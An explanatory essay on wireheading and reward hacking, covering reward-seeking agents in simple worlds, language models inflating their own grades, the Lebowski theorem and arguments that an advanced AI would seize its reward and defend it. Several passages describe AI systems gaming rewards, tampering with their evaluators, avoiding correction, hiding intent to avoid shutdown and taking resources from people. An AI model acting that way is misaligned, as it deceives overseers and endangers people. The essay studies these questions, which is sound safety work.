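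These results come from two simple worlds and one learning method. Metoyer varied few of the method's settings, and a version that explored differently might learn to press once and finish. The results still show that an agent can fail to find the best policy even when the reward has a built-in limit and that policy does the task.

### Rewards that never satiate

In the Snake experiment by Behzadan and colleagues, the "drug" fruit gave the same reward no matter how many the snake had eaten. It also made the snake grow faster, which makes the game harder because the snake must avoid its own body. An ordinary seed gave 20 points and added one unit of length. The drug gave 30 points and added four units in one version, and 120 points and eight units in another. In both, it gave more points at once than a seed but fewer per unit of length added.

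Agents trained with either drug scored worse than agents for which the drug was worthless. Behzadan and colleagues call this addictive behavior, but the agents ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that the agents may have got stuck on a mediocre strategy, which more exploration could fix. Getting stuck in this way is closer to Metoyer's failure of learning than to addiction.

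Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small language models more direct control over their reward. The models answered a question and then graded their own answer from 0 to 1. In one condition, that grade was the reward. The perfect reward is then available every time and never shrinks, so an agent gets less reward if it grades an imperfect answer honestly. They prove that an agent maximizing its reward would always give itself a perfect score.

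The models largely inflated their own grades when those grades set their reward. When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own news summaries this way, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. With an outside grader, both were about 0.20. The model also overrated its summaries when its grades had no effect on its reward, but by about 0.55 rather than about 0.92. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control of the reward added the rest.

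When a model gives itself full marks for every summary, training stops favoring good summaries but doesn't start favoring bad ones. This may be why Mistral-7B, the other model, still got 75% of arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades. The training method also compared each reward with a running average of recent rewards. Once nearly every reward was close to 1, the average would be too, and the model would have little left to learn from. The reward would stay high without training the model to pursue it more and more strongly, much like the fixed r in the previous section.

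### Satisfied in what sense?

Metoyer calls the agents with the button satisfied because their needs, which are three numbers, stayed low. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents felt anything. Researchers who study liking in rats can compare what an animal pursues with how its face reacts to a taste. With Metoyer's agents and the Snake players, they have only actions and rewards to study, and actions can mislead even in people, as with the cocaine users who kept choosing a dose they said did nothing. The language models also produced words and grades, but the grades rated their answers, not their experience, and training had rewarded high grades regardless of the answers' quality.

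Even if a homeostatic agent could feel something, it isn't clear which of its variables would correspond to the feeling. If liking corresponds to the reward, r, the button would bring one burst of pleasure and then almost nothing, because reward comes only from *reducing* a need, and an agent whose needs stay at zero receives none. If contentment corresponds to a low drive, Metoyer's agents were content for most of every attempt, during which they wandered at random.

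## Would a machine that seized its reward go idle?

Metoyer's agents wandered instead of resting, but they were simple programs that mostly failed to learn their task. The prediction that a machine would go idle after seizing its reward is about far more capable systems, which would understand their reward well enough to take control of it.

The best-known version of the prediction that such a machine would go idle is a tongue-in-cheek tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. According to *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, Bach was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined a superintelligent AI that sets out to make paperclips and ends up turning the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Bach wrote that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function",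 and called this the Lebowski theorem, after the layabout hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The idea appeared earlier in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which clever computers work out whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it, and some play stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

### The case for idleness

*The Lebowski Theorem*, a blog post whose writer tries to state arguments against AI catastrophe as fairly as possible without endorsing them, gives a more serious version. Suppose an AI aims to produce as many human smiles as it can and counts them through cameras. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, warned that such a machine might fill space with molecular smiley faces. But a machine able to do that could much more easily feed its cameras pictures of smiles, raise the smile counter directly, or rewrite its code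 to report the largest number it can store. All of these are quicker and less risky than filling space with smiley faces. The same seems true of any other catastrophic plan, so the machine would presumably cheat and leave us alone.

The argument has three premises:

1. Seizing the reward is easier than doing the task.
2. The seized reward satisfies the agent.
3. A satisfied agent has no reason to act.

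Bach's tweet covers only how easy it is to seize the reward. The other two premises are needed to get from cheating to idleness.

In simple cases, an agent that maximizes reward clearly does better by seizing the reward signal. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning, includes a small grid world in which one tile lets the agent alter its own sensors. Every later reward then reads as roughly 10 quadrillion, far more than the agent could get any other way, so visiting the tile is "almost by definition" the rational choice.

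However, the agent should choose the tile because it gives more reward, not because it is easier. One commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* asks whether the argument depends on the AI being lazy. A reward maximizer avoids effort only if its designers penalize it. This is only a small problem for the argument, since seizing the reward would usually give more reward than doing the task, as well as being easier.

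A bigger problem is that keeping the reward is harder than seizing it. Another commenter expects that people would turn off a machine within a few days of it hacking its reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. An agent that cares about next year's reward would therefore have to do more than change a number in memory, and seizing and keeping its reward may not be easier than making paperclips.

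### What would it mean to satisfy the agent?

The distinction between wanting and liking mainly casts doubt on the premise that the seized reward satisfies the agent. A wirehead might badly want the current kept on without being happy at all. In *Are wireheads happy?*, Alexander notes that wireheads look as though they are having fun, because they get upset when someone takes the device away and will do anything to get it back, but this behavior is evidence of wanting.

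"Satisfied" could mean that the agent enjoys its reward, that it has stopped wanting more, or that the number in its reward register can't go any higher. According to the idle-wirehead argument, the agent will go idle because the register is at its maximum, but that doesn't imply that the agent enjoys its reward or has stopped wanting more.

Alexander finds a similar ambiguity in the word "utility". If a person who chooses one thing over another gets more utility from it by definition, then utility tracks wanting. Yet the word also suggests happiness, so an AI that maximizes its utility can sound like one that is making itself happy. (A reader objected that Alexander was himself mixing up two technical meanings of the word, and he agreed.)

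If "satisfied" means "pleased", the distinction between wanting and liking also gives reason to doubt the premise that a satisfied agent has no reason to act. Opioids in the hedonic hotspots made rats enjoy sugar more, and the rats then ate more.

Alexander's unhappy wirehead might still look idle to everyone else, because an animal that presses a lever all day does nothing else. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) describes self-stimulating rats that lose all interest in food, water, sleep and sex. Someone concerned only with whether an AI would dismantle the solar system could find a craving machine as reassuring as a blissful one. But rats would also cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. Whether a machine would do anything comparable depends on how it chooses its actions.

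### Machines that repeat and machines that stay put

The simplest case is a program that learns from experience but can't predict the consequences of actions it hasn't tried. If it gets a reward of 1 each time it presses a button, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the value of pressing settles at 10. Doing something else for one step before returning to the button is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9, so the program presses every time. In a separate essay on wireheading, Tomasik (2014) compares this kind of learner to a light-seeking robot that pushes against a lightbulb forever. He adds that an animal built this way, without boredom or diminishing returns, might keep going until it died of exhaustion or thirst.

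The result is different if the reward arrives whatever the program does. Every action then eventually has a value of 10, so the values give no basis for choosing between actions. The program may drift into random behavior or keep its old routine, depending on the learning method. A cleaning robot with its reward stuck at 1 might go on cleaning.

A program like this wouldn't protect its supply of reward unless experience had taught it to. It might learn to keep away from a person who had often interrupted it, but it could not predict the first interruption, and if that interruption were permanent, the program could never learn from it.

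Byrnes's model of the brain allows for something closer to contented rest. He gives the example of someone having a massage who wants only to lie there and enjoy it. The thought of lying still would normally soon lose its appeal, but during the massage the innate pleasure signal keeps it attractive. The person is still motivated, but only to keep relaxing.

A machine with this design and a permanently high pleasure signal might well stay put. This is the closest case here to the blissful wirehead that people imagine. But the machine would stay put only if the signal continued without any effort on its part. The same person who enjoyed one massage may look for another later, and someone who knows that the session ends in five minutes may even interrupt the pleasure to ask about booking a longer one.

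### Machines that plan ahead

A machine that can foresee its supply of reward ending has a reason to prevent that. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would seize its reward and then defend it.

Suppose people give an agent a high reward whenever the world is as they want it. The agent has to work out whether the reward depends on the state of the world or only on the signal it receives. Both explanations fit everything the agent has seen, because the signal has always followed the state of the world. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates this with an agent that gets its reward when its camera detects a human smile. The agent could test the two explanations by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera. If the reward stays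 high, only the signal matters, and the agent has also found a way to get the reward whenever it likes.

The Oxford article describes the agent as becoming addicted, "much like a heroin addict", but the agent would still think clearly and might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's article in The Conversation, explains that the agent would not stop there because it could always use more energy to reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people would damage the camera. According to the Oxford article, Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

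A simple calculation shows why such an agent would want to protect its supply. Suppose a machine has seized a reward of 1 per step, and at each step there is a chance p that something cuts off the supply for good. The reward it can expect, after discounting, is:

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The table gives this total for machines that care more or less about the future.

| Discount factor γ | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0 |
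|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |

Now suppose the machine can lower the risk from 1% to 0.1% by building a defense, but gets no reward during the ten steps this takes. If γ is 0.99, building the defense raises the expected total from 50 to 74, even allowing for the chance of losing the supply in the meantime. If γ is 0.9, the expected total falls from 9.2 to 3.1, so the machine does better not to build the defense.

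This calculation has no term for craving or pleasure. A machine that has learned the value of its situation perfectly, so that its prediction error averages zero, will still build the defense if γ is high enough. A machine can therefore pursue reward relentlessly without anything like an addict's sensitized wanting.

The calculation supports Cohen and colleagues' claim that the agent would defend its reward, but it doesn't show how far the agent would go. The benefit of extra safety shrinks quickly. With γ at 0.99, removing the last 0.01% of risk adds only 1 to a total of 99. An agent with a better use for its energy would stop before chasing so small a gain, but an agent that cares only about reward has no better use. It might still hold back if a defense took too long to build, or if building it might provoke people into switching the agent off. A fairly weak agent might do best to keep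 working normally and avoid suspicion.

A machine that can rewrite itself would expect no extra reward from simply changing its own estimate of the risk to zero. It would have to decide on this change using its current estimate, and by that estimate, a false belief does nothing to stop an asteroid.

The agent also might never run the experiment with the photograph. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent that judges each action by the worst result that any reasonably plausible explanation predicts. One plausible explanation is that the reward depends on the satisfaction of its operators, who would presumably be dissatisfied with an agent that tampered with its reward. The pessimistic agent therefore leaves the camera alone, whereas an ordinary agent would try to test which explanation is correct.

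Planning can look like craving from the outside. In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, a 2011 follow-up, Alexander imagines hating every second at the slot machines but staying because he might miss the jackpot. He asks whether he is an addict or just someone willing to do what it takes to win, and concludes that the language of preference isn't much help. One possible test is to change the agent's beliefs. A planner would stop building defenses if it became certain its supply was safe, but craving can continue in people who know they have nothing to gain.

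### Machines that might rest

A machine with γ at 0 maximizes only its current reward, so it gains nothing from protecting its supply, as the top row of the table shows. Cohen and colleagues list this short-sightedness, usually called myopia, among the possible ways to avoid the danger, though they have concerns about all the approaches they discuss. A machine that ignores later reward is also less useful for tasks that take a long time.

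An agent that reaches a cap on its reward may still have more to gain, depending on what the cap applies to. The machine in the table can never get more than 1 per step, but it can still gain by making the reward last longer. Pointing to a cap is therefore not enough, by itself, to answer Cohen and colleagues.

A cap on the *total* reward is more promising, but in Metoyer's worlds an agent that has reached the limit of 0.75 can still lose reward as its needs grow. If such an agent could run forever, and someone took its button away and its three needs rose to their maximum of 1 and stayed there, its total would eventually fall by about 3. The agent would therefore have some reason to protect the button, but the cap means it would never give up more than about 3 units of reward to do so. An agent with few other uses for its time might still go to a lot of trouble.

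Suppose instead that the agent can collect at most 100 units of reward in its lifetime and can never lose them. Once it has them all, every action is equally good, so it has no reason to choose resting over anything else. Designers who wanted it to rest would have to put a small penalty on activity. If the agent weren't certain that it had collected all 100, it could also keep checking.

At least one program went idle after changing its own goals. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, could rewrite the rules it used to evaluate its discoveries. When Lenat left it running overnight, he often found it "dead" in the morning. Yampolskiy quotes his explanation that the program had come to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, so it could meet its goal perfectly by doing nothing.

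Eurisko stopped because its new goal happened to reward inactivity, so it doesn't confirm the prediction that a machine that seized its reward would go idle. When it tampered with its evaluations in another way, it stayed active. One of its rules searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among the rules that deserved credit for them. It earned a very high rating without contributing anything.

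### Is the comparison with people a mistake?

Describing a machine as craving or contented may seem anthropomorphic. Yampolskiy knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense, though he finds it tempting to equate a machine's pursuit of reward with human pleasure-seeking. He also sees no reason to think that taking points away from a machine would hurt it.

This is a good reason not to predict that a machine would crave its reward just because addicts crave drugs. But the prediction that the machine would go idle also relies on a comparison with people, because it treats a machine with maximum reward like a person who has everything they want. Without that comparison, we have to predict the machine's next action from its decision rule, and a planner that maximizes future reward would often act to protect its supply of reward.

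People are also a poor example of the Lebowski theorem. One commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* points out that many people pursue goals much harder than getting large amounts of drugs. In his essay on wireheading, Tomasik attributes this to people caring about more than their own happiness. They would refuse to use a machine that offered a perfectly happy illusion because it would leave their children without a parent and their work undone.

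### Would the machine refuse to cheat?

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AIs would refuse in much the same way. In the passage that *The Lebowski Theorem* quotes, he imagines a machine whose goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. It keeps a count of its wins in memory and could easily increase the count without playing. But if it correctly understands what a game of chess is, it will see that this wins no games. It will also foresee that if it spent its time increasing the count, it would win fewer games than before. It should therefore leave the count alone, and even protect itself against the temptation to change it.

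Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining that Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would make him more likely to kill.

Tomasik suggests that whether a machine cheats depends on when it evaluates an action. If it uses the score it will have *after* rewriting its code, it goes ahead, because that score will be the highest possible. If it judges the result by the standards it has *before* the change, it leaves its code alone, because the change would make it stop pursuing its goals. He isn't sure this is right, and he mentions having heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves.

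Defenders of the Lebowski theorem reply that the designers gave the machine a counter and a rule for recognizing wins, so it has no reason to care what they meant. They also argue that a machine able to recognize every way of cheating at chess should understand what people mean when they ask it not to cause a catastrophe, so if machines naturally refuse to cheat, making them safe should be easy. The theorem's opponents answer that designers would have many chances to get the goal wrong, and that a single failure could be catastrophic.

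The reply about the counter is more convincing. Omohundro's conclusion follows for a machine whose goal is to win at chess, but he assumes that the machine has that goal. A machine that learned from reward may have acquired a goal in the world, a goal of getting reward, or a mixture of the two. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that training can push a model some way towards pursuing its grader's approval.

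Some researchers have tried to build reward learners that would behave more like Omohundro's chess machine. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about what it should value, not as the thing to maximize. They also restrict its actions to remove the incentive to wirehead, without having to list every action that would count as cheating. The restriction matters because an agent that is still learning its goal may have a reason to interfere with the learning process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to find out whether people want rocks or diamonds, but discovers that it can get more reward by changing its reward function and avoiding correction.

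Even if Omohundro is right, his argument doesn't support the prediction that a wireheaded machine would go idle, because a machine that won't tamper with its counter keeps playing chess and guards the counter. The main exception is a machine whose goal in the world turns out to need no work. One commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* imagines a paperclip maker that concludes the universe is infinite and so must already contain infinitely many paperclips, and then stops without having tampered with anything.

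### Could idleness make AI safer?

If clever machines tended to seize their reward and then stop, developers could deliberately leave the reward easy to seize. A machine that became dangerously capable would then disable itself before it did any harm.

Relying on a machine to go idle once it seizes its reward might work if it optimizes only for immediate reward, but most of the safety would then come from its short-sightedness. A far-sighted machine could seize the same reward and then treat its developers as the main threat to its supply.

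Developers would also probably try to fix the weakness. Lenat stopped Eurisko from going dead by putting the code that evaluated its work out of its reach. Yampolskiy notes that nobody would have a reason to pay for machines that ignore their orders and reward themselves. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told Tomasik that the AIs that don't wirehead would be the ones to survive. Repairs would probably remove the easiest ways of cheating first. The remaining methods would be harder, and a machine capable of using them would be better able to defend what it had seized.

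### "Wanting without liking is hell"

A machine that never rests may endanger people, but it could also be badly off itself. In his paper on the moral status of reinforcement learners, Tomasik quotes the remark that "wanting without liking is hell" and writes that drug addicts and wireheads may stimulate themselves uncontrollably without enjoying it.

The remark comes from a slide in the psychologist Rick Hanson's *The Not-Craving Brain* (2011), a talk about how people can become calmer and more contented. The next line is "Liking without wanting is heaven", followed by a warning that the brain usually craves what it likes. The woman who begged her family to limit her access to her thalamic stimulator is perhaps the closest human example of the hell he describes, although she seems to have got some pleasure from using it.

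A machine that wanted without liking would suffer only if the wanting felt bad. A planner that guards its camera because it calculates that doing so is best might feel nothing. Tomasik gives present-day reinforcement learners a very small but nonzero moral importance, so on his view the possibility of such suffering deserves some concern. If liking corresponds to r, as he tentatively suggests, a program that holds its own r at the maximum would have plenty of liking. The worse case would be a machine whose tendency to act had been artificially strengthened but which got no reward.
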